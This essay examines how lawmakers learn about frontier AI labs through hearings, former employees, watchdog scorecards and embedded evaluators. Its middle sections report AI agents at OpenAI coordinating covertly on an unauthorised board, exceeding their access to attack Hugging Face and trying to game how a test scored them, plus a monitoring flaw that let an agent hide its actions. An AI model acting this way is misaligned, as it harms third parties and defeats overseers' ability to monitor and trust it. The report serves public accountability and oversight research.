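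From September to December 2023, Senator Chuck Schumer and three colleagues held nine AI Insight Forums, closed-door discussions between senators and invited guests. About half of the twenty or so guests at the first were current or former heads of technology companies, including Altman, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Union leaders, civil rights advocates and a few independent researchers, such as Deborah Raji of Berkeley, also attended. The guest lists broadened later, and the eighth forum, on catastrophic risk, included Malo Bourgon, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Many guests published written statements, but reporters could not watch a company's representative respond to a critic. Elizabeth Warren and Josh Hawley, senators from opposite parties, objected to the format.

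The September 2024 hearing was titled "Insiders' Perspectives", so its organisers meant to hear from people who had been inside the companies. Toner, who was on OpenAI's board when it removed Altman, testified that the leading companies were serious about building artificial general intelligence. Harris argued that voluntary self-regulation would not work. Saunders's account of weak security at OpenAI was the most specific claim that day.

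These witnesses also show why it is hard to sort people into insiders and outsiders. By 2024 Toner worked at a Georgetown University research centre, Harris taught at Berkeley and Mitchell worked for Hugging Face. A count by current employer would have included two academics, even though four of the witnesses were former insiders. Toner and Harris could inform the public using knowledge from their old positions without depending on those companies for a salary, although Toner's centre had received most of its money from Open Philanthropy, a funder with its own ties to the labs.

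### Former employees at the New York City Council

On 5 October 2026 the New York City Council held a hearing on ten AI bills, its first before all 51 members since 2022. Stan (2026) reported in *More likely than not that humanity loses control* that Coxon appeared voluntarily and in person, while Kokotajlo and Turner testified remotely under subpoena. A subpoena can help a willing witness who is still bound by confidentiality, because he can say the law required him to answer, but neither man's reasons are public.

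Coxon said that AI now writes most of the code at the labs, and that staff no longer check it very carefully. He had left Anthropic only a month before, so he had first-hand knowledge of something outsiders could not observe. He also called for a slowdown in developing the most advanced models. The Business Times reported that he thought a "kill switch", one of the council's proposals, might help in the short term but would probably not be enough in the long term.

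Turner gave the most detailed account of a company's decision. He had tried to stop Google's deal with the Pentagon by sending Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, 25 pages of contract terms and oversight measures. According to Turner, Google signed while senior policy staff were still reviewing them. He had already told this story in an essay in July, but council members could now question him about it. No outsider could have described that internal dispute, though Google might describe it differently.

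Kokotajlo had left OpenAI two and a half years before he testified, and his testimony shows how an insider's knowledge becomes dated. *"AI 인류 장악 확률 33%"... 이조차 낙관적이라는 연구원의 증언*, an article on the Korean news site OhmyNews, reports that he based his description of the labs' culture on what he saw at OpenAI and what friends at OpenAI and Anthropic still tell him. He also read out a current OpenAI researcher's admission that he barely looks at raw code any more. Kokotajlo's remark that OpenAI took days to discover its agents' attack on Hugging Face matched what published reports had already established. On these points he was more an informed commentator with good contacts than a direct witness. The council could not question his friends, but they might never have agreed to testify.

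### What the companies' staff could answer

None of the four companies sent its chief executive. The Business Times reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to take part after the office of Julie Menin, the council's speaker, warned that it could subpoena them. SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, sent no one despite a subpoena, and Menin said she would ask a judge to enforce it.

Three of the four company witnesses worked on policy. The fourth, Graham, runs Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities. They answered questions under oath, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026), a privacy advocacy non-profit. Menin asked them to estimate the risk of a worst-case catastrophe, and none could. Dwyer said she didn't know, and that it did not matter whether the chance was 1, 10 or 20 per cent because none of those levels was acceptable.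 Menin called the answer "flippant at best", according to *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (KSAT, 2026), an Associated Press report.

Among the former employees, Coxon thought it more likely than not that humanity would lose control of AI on the current path, and Turner put the chance of an AI takeover at about one in three. These are personal judgements, not evidence that the companies were hiding something. Nobody has a reliable way to measure the risk, so Dwyer's refusal to give a number was defensible. But the council heard estimates only from people who were sounding an alarm, and the people who declined to give one worked for companies that a high estimate would hurt. An independent expert could have explained why honest people disagree so widely about the figure.

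Menin also asked whether the companies had liability insurance that would cover a catastrophe, and EPIC noted that none of their representatives could confirm that they did. This was a better question than the one about probability because it has a factual answer and a council member can ask it without technical training.

Dwyer was less helpful on OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers four days earlier. She said she had not been involved and did not know whether the company had fired them for sharing information, according to Dugan's Wall Street Journal report, *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails*. She added that OpenAI had strong policies against retaliation. A company can comply with a request to testify by sending someone who knows little about the subject that most interests the committee. The committee can avoid this only by naming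 the people it wants.

### Ten hours and 106 speakers

The best-remembered speakers at the New York City Council's hearing on AI risks, the former and current employees of AI companies, were seven of 106. *NYC Council hearing transcripts* (2026), an archive run by the civic technology group BetaNYC, includes council members in that total and puts the hearing's length at just over ten hours. According to Chen (2026), in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*, the city also planned to send four officials, including the head of its cyber command and the commissioner for consumer and worker protection. Such officials have no obvious stake in a lab, but their jobs do not require them to know how a frontier model works.

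The former employees spoke first. EPIC's link to its own testimony starts almost nine hours into the video. EPIC's lawyer, Mayu Tobin-Miyaji, wanted the council to address harms that AI already causes New Yorkers, a subject that did not require inside knowledge of an AI lab.

The DSA Tech Action Working Group's *Listen to New Yorkers Not Billionaires* (2026), a guide to testifying by a group of democratic socialists, had complained beforehand that Menin was giving chief executives the spotlight. That fear proved exaggerated, because the executives she invited did not come. The guide also told readers that they did not need to be AI experts to describe how AI was affecting them, and suggested facial recognition and electricity bills as subjects. This part of its criticism is stronger. The former employees and the companies disagreed about how responsibly the companies were acting, but both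 talked mainly about extremely powerful systems, whereas a resident misidentified by facial recognition would have had a different complaint.

Organisers can also hold a smaller hearing. One on the New York AI Act, a bill on automated decisions, had six panels (New York State Senate, 2026), while the council had scheduled 14. The notice for a January hearing on high-risk uses of AI limited oral testimony to invited witnesses (New York State Senate, 2026). The council let anyone register to speak, but many who did had to wait until the evening.

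BetaNYC also publishes each speaker's talking time, so a researcher could calculate how much of the ten hours went to former employees, company staff, academics, advocates and officials. That would be a better measure than a witness list, where a professor with three minutes on the twelfth panel and a former employee with an hour of questions on the first each count as one witness.

### Counts of witnesses and lobbyists

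In *How Are Politicians Informed?* (2023), Pamela Ban, Ju Yeon Park and Hye Young You compiled records of 755,540 witnesses at 74,082 US congressional hearings from 1960 to 2018 and sorted them by affiliation. They found that partisan considerations affect how much committees rely on outsiders and which outsiders they choose, so a witness list partly reflects what the committee wanted to hear. The data cover all subjects and end before the current labs became prominent, but researchers could apply the same method to AI hearings since 2023 and add a category for former lab employees.

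Access looks less balanced in lobbying records than in hearings. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in the European Union, examined the European Commission's published records of senior officials' meetings about AI in 2023, while the AI Act was being negotiated. Of 97 meetings, 84 were with companies and trade associations, 12 with civil society groups and one with academics or a research institute.

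In the United States, the consumer group Public Citizen used federal lobbying disclosures to count more than 3,400 lobbyists who worked on AI issues in 2023. It classified about 85 per cent of them as working for corporations or business groups. Public Citizen opposes corporate influence, but it worked from public records that others can check. Its figures cover companies of all kinds, from banks to hospitals, so they do not measure the influence of frontier labs. They also leave out the phone calls and informal conversations in which an academic might advise an official.

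If these figures are roughly right, public hearings are one of the few places where a former employee or an independent academic gets as much attention as a company. Losing independent witnesses there would matter more than one might expect from how few hearings there are.

### Advice outside the hearing room

Legislators also get technical advice from sources other than witnesses. The Congressional Research Service answers members' questions in confidence and writes non-partisan reports. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, set up a science and technology team in 2019 that publishes assessments of new technologies, including AI.

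Congress used to have its own agency for this work, the Office of Technology Assessment, which it created in 1972 and stopped funding in 1995, when the agency's budget was a little over $20 million a year. A board with equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats oversaw it. Its staff wrote long studies with help from advisory panels that included both industry experts and their critics. A company's engineer could explain how a system worked, but public employees with no stake in the company decided what the report would conclude. Critics complained that the studies took too long, often a year or more. At that pace, a study of a frontier model would now be out of date before it was finished. Britain's smaller Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, founded in 1989, still exists.

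Temporary fellows paid by outside organisations fill part of the gap. They include scientists on long-running programmes and, more recently, AI specialists whom the Horizon Institute for Public Service places in congressional offices and federal agencies. Politico reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy was Horizon's main funder, and critics told Politico that the fellows might shift lawmakers' attention from present harms to remote catastrophes. The host offices supervise the fellows, so the donor does not dictate their advice, but its funding affects which kinds of expert are available. A fellow's advice is private, unlike a witness's testimony, so nobody outside the office can challenge it.

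Senators sometimes consult independent experts in private. According to *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026), Sanders planned a bipartisan briefing for 16 September with three speakers: Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google three years before; Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology; and Ajeya Cotra, who had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face. Only Hinton was a former lab employee. People who see only televised hearings might therefore underestimate how often lawmakers hear from outsiders, although the public doesn't benefit from advice given in private.

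A city has less help of this kind. The council's staff prepared a briefing paper dated 2 October, three days before the hearing.

### Whom reporters quote

In *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), J. Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen of Oxford University examined 760 articles about AI published by six British news outlets in the first eight months of that year. About a third of the articles' sources came from industry, almost twice the share from academia. Nearly 60 per cent of the articles were about industry products, announcements or initiatives.

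That study is a useful baseline, but it describes the press four years before ChatGPT. It also sorted sources by affiliation, and someone like Coxon would be hard to place because reporters quote him as a person who used to work in the industry. A repeat of the study would need a separate category for former employees and a rule for how long after leaving a lab a person belongs in it.

Coverage of the New York hearing is a small test of whether reporters now rely on former employees. The Associated Press and Wall Street Journal reports directly quote five of the 106 speakers between them: Coxon, Turner, Dwyer, Graham and Menin. Two had left AI companies, two worked for them and one was a politician. Neither article quotes an academic or an advocacy group from the hearing. Reporters had good reasons for these choices, since Coxon was already famous and the companies were answering his accusations.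 Deadlines probably mattered too, because Stan's article appeared before the hearing had finished and could not have described the later panels. Two articles about one event are weak evidence about the press in general, but they suggest that the order in which a committee schedules speakers partly determines whom the public hears.

Publishers can also have financial ties to AI companies. Dugan's article discloses that News Corp, which owns the Journal, has a content-licensing partnership with OpenAI and a commercial agreement with Google. That does not mean News Corp influenced his reporting, which was critical of OpenAI. But readers deciding whose account to trust should consider a newspaper's financial ties as well as a witness's.

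A resignation can also reach legislators through the press, without a hearing. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credited Coxon's posts with uniting three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate behind one bill, which it said a decade of hearings had not done. The article probably gives Coxon too much credit, given how much else was happening that month.

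### Former insiders and independent witnesses

Former insiders have taken the most prominent places at some recent hearings, but they have not entirely replaced independent witnesses. Advocates testified in New York, and Sanders's list favoured people who had never worked for a lab. Former insiders can also describe events inside the companies. Marcus could point out in 2023 that Altman had avoided a question, but unlike Turner, he could not have told the senators how Google's managers handled an internal objection to a military contract.

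Legislators get a narrower range of views if they hear only from people who have worked at the labs. Former employees may have shares or friendships that colour their accounts, and they may also have learned from colleagues to treat certain assumptions as obvious, such as how soon AI will be able to improve itself. People who doubt that timetable are less likely to have joined a lab, and so less likely to testify as former employees. A hearing between a lab and its former staff can therefore include fierce argument about the company's behaviour and still leave an important assumption unexamined.

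An independent expert is most useful when she can respond to an insider's testimony. Coxon told the council that staff no longer check AI-written code very carefully. A software engineering researcher testifying beside him could have told members to ask what share of code changes a person reads before the company uses them, how that share has changed in the past year, and how many serious faults reviewers still find. The council could then have asked the companies' representatives those questions while they were under oath.

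## Watchdogs and evaluators as substitutes for insiders

A legislator who has no former employee to advise her can still prepare hard questions for a lab, because several outside groups track what the labs promise and do. These watchdog projects work mostly from documents the companies have published. Embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside a lab on agreed terms, see some of what it keeps private. If these outsiders could tell the public most of what a worried employee knows, it would matter less how many critics the labs hire.

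### Grading the labs from public documents

The Future of Life Institute published the fourth edition of its scorecard, the *AI Safety Index*, in July 2026. Its staff gathered evidence on nine companies under 37 headings, such as whether outsiders test a model before release and whether employees can safely report concerns. They used company documents, research papers, test results and news reports up to 3 June. They also sent each company a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai answered. xAI, which had answered the previous survey, did not.

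Seven outside experts, most of them professors, then gave each company a letter grade in the subjects they knew best. Each expert decided how much weight every piece of evidence deserved. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each of six domains, then averaged the six results. These are the overall grades of five companies, with their grades in two of the domains:

| Company | Overall (out of 4.3) | Existential safety | Governance and accountability |
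|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | D+ | B |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | D+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | D | C− |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | F | D+ |
| xAI | F (0.65) | F | F |

The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their models came close to a danger threshold. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had put a durable replacement in place. Outsiders can establish a retreat like this by comparing two versions of a policy, which an employee of one lab is badly placed to do for nine labs.

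The institute acknowledged that it cannot verify what companies say and has to assume that their official reports are true. It did not try to judge how much each company spends on protecting its model weights, because companies rarely disclose this. It relied on investigative reporters for practices that companies had not made public, so some of its evidence came indirectly from insiders. For example, Meta's written whistleblowing policy looked reasonable, but the reviewers thought Meta undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

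Some of the headings reflect the institute's own politics. For example, a company gets credit for endorsing the Statement on Superintelligence, the call for a prohibition that the institute organised and Carlsmith hesitated to sign. A lab that sincerely disagrees with the statement therefore loses marks, though only under one heading of 37.

SaferAI, a non-profit research group, rates only the companies' safety frameworks, the documents in which they explain how they will manage severe risks. Its researchers Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 34 per cent.

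An earlier table from the Future of Life Institute (2025) shows how such a score is built. Anthropic got 50 per cent for covering the risks that researchers have already described, and 10 per cent for justifying the ones it left out. These criteria count equally, so it scored 30 per cent for dealing with known risks. That part makes up 40 per cent of "risk identification", which is a quarter of the total, so it added 3 points out of 100 to Anthropic's score. The arithmetic is transparent, but someone had to judge that Anthropic deserved 50 per cent rather than 40.

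Stelling and colleagues also found that many commitments were too vague for anyone to tell whether the company had kept them, a problem that limits every project of this kind. Outsiders can check a promise to run a test every three months, but not a promise of "appropriate" safeguards. Low marks for vagueness give companies some reason to be more precise.

Zach Stein-Perlman ran AI Lab Watch, which he described in *Introducing AI Lab Watch* as unincorporated, unfunded and "just me". He listed actions that labs should take to improve safety and judged how far each lab had taken them. The July 2025 copy of his scorecard gave Anthropic 35 per cent for sharing information about risks, OpenAI 32, Google DeepMind 13, and Meta and Microsoft 0 (Stein-Perlman, 2025). When he announced that version in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, he said he did not "feel great about the numbers"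 and saw the site mostly as a collection of information.

He also ran a site that examined whether the labs' tests for dangerous abilities supported the conclusions they drew. AI Lab Watch's *I made a new safety scorecard* calls it "approximately the only analysis" of these tests that he knew of. According to the Future of Life Institute, he last updated both sites in September 2025. SaferAI had updated its ratings as recently as July 2026, and the institute publishes its index about twice a year. AI Lab Watch had no donor to please, but nobody else was paid to continue the work when he turned to other things.

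### From a promise to a missed deadline

The Midas Project, a small American non-profit run by Tyler Johnston, tracks specific promises by AI companies and records changes to their policy pages. In March 2025 it noticed that Anthropic had removed from its website a list of its commitments to the Biden administration. Anthropic said it still stood by them. An outsider could discover the edit by comparing the site with saved copies of old pages.

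The project's most clear-cut case concerned xAI, and the public record contains nearly every step:

- In May 2024 xAI and other companies promised, at an AI summit in Seoul, to publish safety frameworks before the next summit in February 2025.
- On 10 February 2025 xAI published a draft. It applied only to future models that the company had not begun to develop, and xAI said it would issue a revised version within three months.
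- On 10 May the three months ran out without a new version. The Midas Project recorded the failure, and TechCrunch reported it a few days later.
- In July xAI released Grok 4 without a report on its safety testing.
- In August it published both a framework and a report on Grok 4.

Outsiders could see that xAI had missed its own deadline. But in July they could not tell from the company's documents whether it had skipped the safety tests or had run them and withheld the results. Dan Hendrycks, who advised xAI on safety, wrote on X that the company had tested the model for dangerous abilities. Outsiders learned this only because he chose to post it, and he did not include the results. An employee could also have known whether anyone had read those results before the release, and whether a bad one would have delayed it. A year later the Future of Life Institute's reviewers still found no procedure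 at xAI that connected crossing a danger threshold to a decision about release.

Other cases are disputes over what a company's promise means. In February 2026 the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had treated as highly capable at hacking, without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous. It said the safeguards were required only for models that could also work alone for long periods, and that its tests suggested this one could not. Outsiders can argue about the wording, but only someone who attended OpenAI's internal meetings would know whether it adopted that reading before the release or after the complaint.

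The group's best-known work, The OpenAI Files, came out in June 2025. The Midas Project compiled it with the Tech Oversight Project, another American watchdog, and grouped documents and press reports on OpenAI under themes such as its restructuring, its chief executive's integrity and conflicts of interest. It is useful because it lets a reporter or a state attorney general see years of scattered evidence together. But much of that evidence, including the exit papers that Vox published, had reached the public through former OpenAI employees. The compilers kept these insiders' disclosures in public view and did not have to find new ones.

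### The Hugging Face investigation

When the Future of Life Institute published its index in early July 2026, OpenAI ranked first among the nine companies for assessing risks. Days later, its agents attacked Hugging Face. The reviewers had, however, given OpenAI a D+ for existential safety, a domain that includes monitoring models in internal use, and had advised the company to evaluate the risks before using models internally. They could not have known that two employees had already warned executives about poor monitoring during tests.

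After Hugging Face reported the attack, OpenAI let outsiders examine the records. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt and two METR employees initially had two days on site, and that OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in total.

METR and Redwood Research published their findings on 26 August, the same day OpenAI released its own account. According to METR, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had thought were isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the test would score them, and less to steal the answers.

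These were important facts, and few OpenAI employees could have published them. But there was far more material than three people could read in six days, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Greenblatt wrote that the agents' summaries often left out key details, were wrong or were overconfident.

The investigation also led METR's president, Chris Painter, to testify about the incident to the US Senate on 30 September, according to METR's list of its publications. His access had made him a well-informed witness, although he was an outsider and owned no shares in the company.

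The investigators went in because everyone already knew that something had happened. Nobody had invited them to look for a problem beforehand.

### Working inside a lab on its terms

In a separate exercise from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood had each sent one researcher to OpenAI to test the system it uses to monitor its agents. The researchers found a weakness that would have let an agent hide hundreds of its actions. According to *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its live safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

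OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The company could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it removed. OpenAI's old exit agreement similarly concealed its own restrictions from readers. METR and Redwood accepted the terms for a pilot and said they expected more transparency in future.

Anthropic offered much better terms in October, when it gave six METR employees laptops, office space and access to its internal tools. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that their access is broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. METR may publish without the company's approval, though Anthropic may ask for redactions in narrow categories, including customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture.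 METR can describe what kind of information it removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, a summary of a TechCrunch story.

METR is the only evaluator with such access. The same report describes two lower levels of access, and evaluators at the lowest level, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish their results.

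On 12 September, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators. OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the first four groups on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Three days earlier, Transluce, a non-profit research lab, had written in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce will publish a list of the access it requested and what OpenAI refused.

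The table compares the terms of three of these arrangements with those of an ordinary employee, using Carlsmith's account of Anthropic's publication rules.

| | Employee | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size and length | Often years | Six people | Six people, four months | Six weeks |
| Conversations with staff | Any colleague | Staff encouraged to share, except in listed categories | Approved staff; OpenAI joins in if others make contact | Approved researchers |
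| Publication | Company approves writing about her own work | No approval; narrow redactions | Two reports; redactions | One report; redactions, and nothing about internal-only models |
| May explain what is missing | Usually not | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All three evaluators can publish more than an employee can. Under Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI, for instance, OpenAI may not remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls its right to explain its own limits essential. If OpenAI redacts the evidence for a conclusion, readers will at least learn that there is evidence they have not seen. A current employee who wrote the same thing about her employer's secrets might lose her job.

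Employees learn far more than outside assessors. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complaining that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff message one another. She also thought interviews with employees mattered because "they tell you what you're missing".

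Apollo's rules make such interviews difficult. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Even after an approved interview, Apollo cannot publish what it heard unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may report a refusal to confirm. A nervous employee is unlikely to volunteer a concern on those terms. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to talk to people outside the list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

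Model architecture is a harder subject for outside evaluators. The dispute before the October firings was about whether the design of OpenAI's newest model hid its reasoning. Anthropic's agreement with METR does not cover architecture, so METR might not learn enough to settle a similar dispute at Anthropic. An Anthropic researcher might know the answer but could not publish it.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed OpenAI's agreements because the company made them voluntarily, but argued that they did not meet Altman's pledge. This argument seems right, though the pledge had no deadline, so OpenAI may still keep it. Transluce expects broader access in early 2027. Mother Jones was harsher, objecting that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the assessors may examine. The parent organisation of Mother Jones is suing OpenAI, but the published terms support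 the criticism.

Even METR's team at Anthropic may be too small to audit the lab. Jacob Krell, an executive at the security company Suzu Labs, said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Anthropic had compared the arrangement to regulators stationing inspectors in large banks, but Krell pointed out that banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of records. He expected METR's six people to spend most of their time just keeping up with what they were given.

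Government testers have also been limited by the access companies give them. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute could not properly check the final version of GPT-5.5's safeguards before the model's release. OpenAI said its own outside testers had confirmed that the safeguards worked. An employee on the safeguards team could have known whether the final version was as good as the company claimed.

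Evaluators who depend on a lab's goodwill may soften their conclusions to keep it. METR's record with Anthropic gives some reassurance. In October 2025, after reading an unredacted draft, METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models posed very little risk of sabotage, and it published its view of the redactions in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). But METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that another Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR had seen five passages missing from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic has continued to let METR review later reports.

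METR's arrangements with other labs have been more restrictive. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR examined the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but the companies approved which non-public information it could disclose. METR said that, except where the report noted otherwise, nothing the companies withheld was important to its conclusions.

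### Subpoenas and funding

Watchdogs can read a lab's website without its permission, but the lab can still make their work harder. OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven non-profits that had criticised it as part of its lawsuit with Elon Musk, according to NBC News. Tyler Johnston said OpenAI asked his organisation, the Midas Project, for a list of everyone with whom it had discussed the company's restructuring, including journalists, congressional offices and former employees. The Midas Project had taken no part in the lawsuit. Johnston also said that insurers afterwards refused to cover his organisation.

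Jason Kwon, by then OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended the subpoena to Encode, whose lawyer Nathan Calvin had accused the company of intimidation. Kwon said that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk, that Musk had a commercial interest in hurting OpenAI, and that the company wanted to know who was funding its opponents. That is a fair question in a lawsuit, and Musk does own a competitor, but Encode and the Midas Project could have answered it in a sentence, and both denied that he funded them. Kwon's explanation does less to explain why OpenAI demanded the names of former employees. Someone leaving OpenAI who is thinking of talking to a watchdog now has to consider that the company might obtain a record of the conversation.

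The subpoenas also create a possible conflict of interest in the scorecards. Sneha Revanur, who founded Encode, is one of the seven experts who graded OpenAI for the Future of Life Institute. The institute said it chose experts without conflicts of interest, but being subpoenaed by a company gives a reviewer a reason to dislike it. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot check whether hers was unusually low. Averaging the reviewers' grades limits the effect of any one grade.

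None of these groups depends on a lab for most of its income, as far as is known, but their money still comes with connections:

- **The Future of Life Institute** received a very large donation of cryptocurrency in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. Musk gave it $10 million in 2015, which has not kept his company xAI from getting an F.
- **The Midas Project** and its partner said they had received no money or help for The OpenAI Files from Musk, Anthropic or any other competitor of OpenAI.
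- **METR** announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, according to METR.
- **Transluce** is not accepting payment for its work at OpenAI, though the company covers the computing costs.
- **Goodfire** is a company that makes tools for examining the inside of AI models. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

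Goodfire is the hardest to see as a watchdog. OpenAI described its researchers as the main audience for Goodfire's findings, and Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked a lot like contract work. Goodfire's tools may well make OpenAI's models safer, but that would not make it a witness a legislator could call to contradict OpenAI.

### What outsiders would not think to ask

Watchdogs are good substitutes for insiders for checking whether a lab kept a promise with a deadline, and they are better than insiders at comparing labs. Evaluators with access can also test a company's claims about its own safety, as METR did with Anthropic's risk report and OpenAI's monitoring. Both watchdogs and evaluators start from questions that outsiders have already thought to ask.

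In early 2024 hardly anyone outside OpenAI had a reason to ask about its exit papers, and a scorecard based on public documents could have given the company a perfect score for its treatment of employees. Kelsey Piper learned of the papers because someone who had seen them was willing to talk. The Future of Life Institute now grades labs on their whistleblowing policies and on whether their staff feel safe raising concerns.

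The AI Whistleblower Initiative helped the institute with that part of its research. The Initiative's Third Opinion service can tell an employee whether a concern is technically sound before she takes the risk of reporting it. This matters because people often keep quiet when they are unsure. An engineer who sees strange behaviour in a test may assume someone more senior has already dealt with it. But because the employee is not allowed to reveal anything confidential, the outside experts have to judge a general description and may get the answer wrong.

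Psst, a non-profit co-founded by Amber Scorah, addresses a different problem, that one person may know only part of what happened. It lets workers in technology companies put information into an encrypted "digital safe" and leave it there until someone else deposits something similar. Psst's lawyers can then help them decide what to do together. Several cautious employees could establish a pattern that none would have reported alone. Either service could bring the public something that no scorecard would have found, if an employee has noticed it and is willing to write it down.
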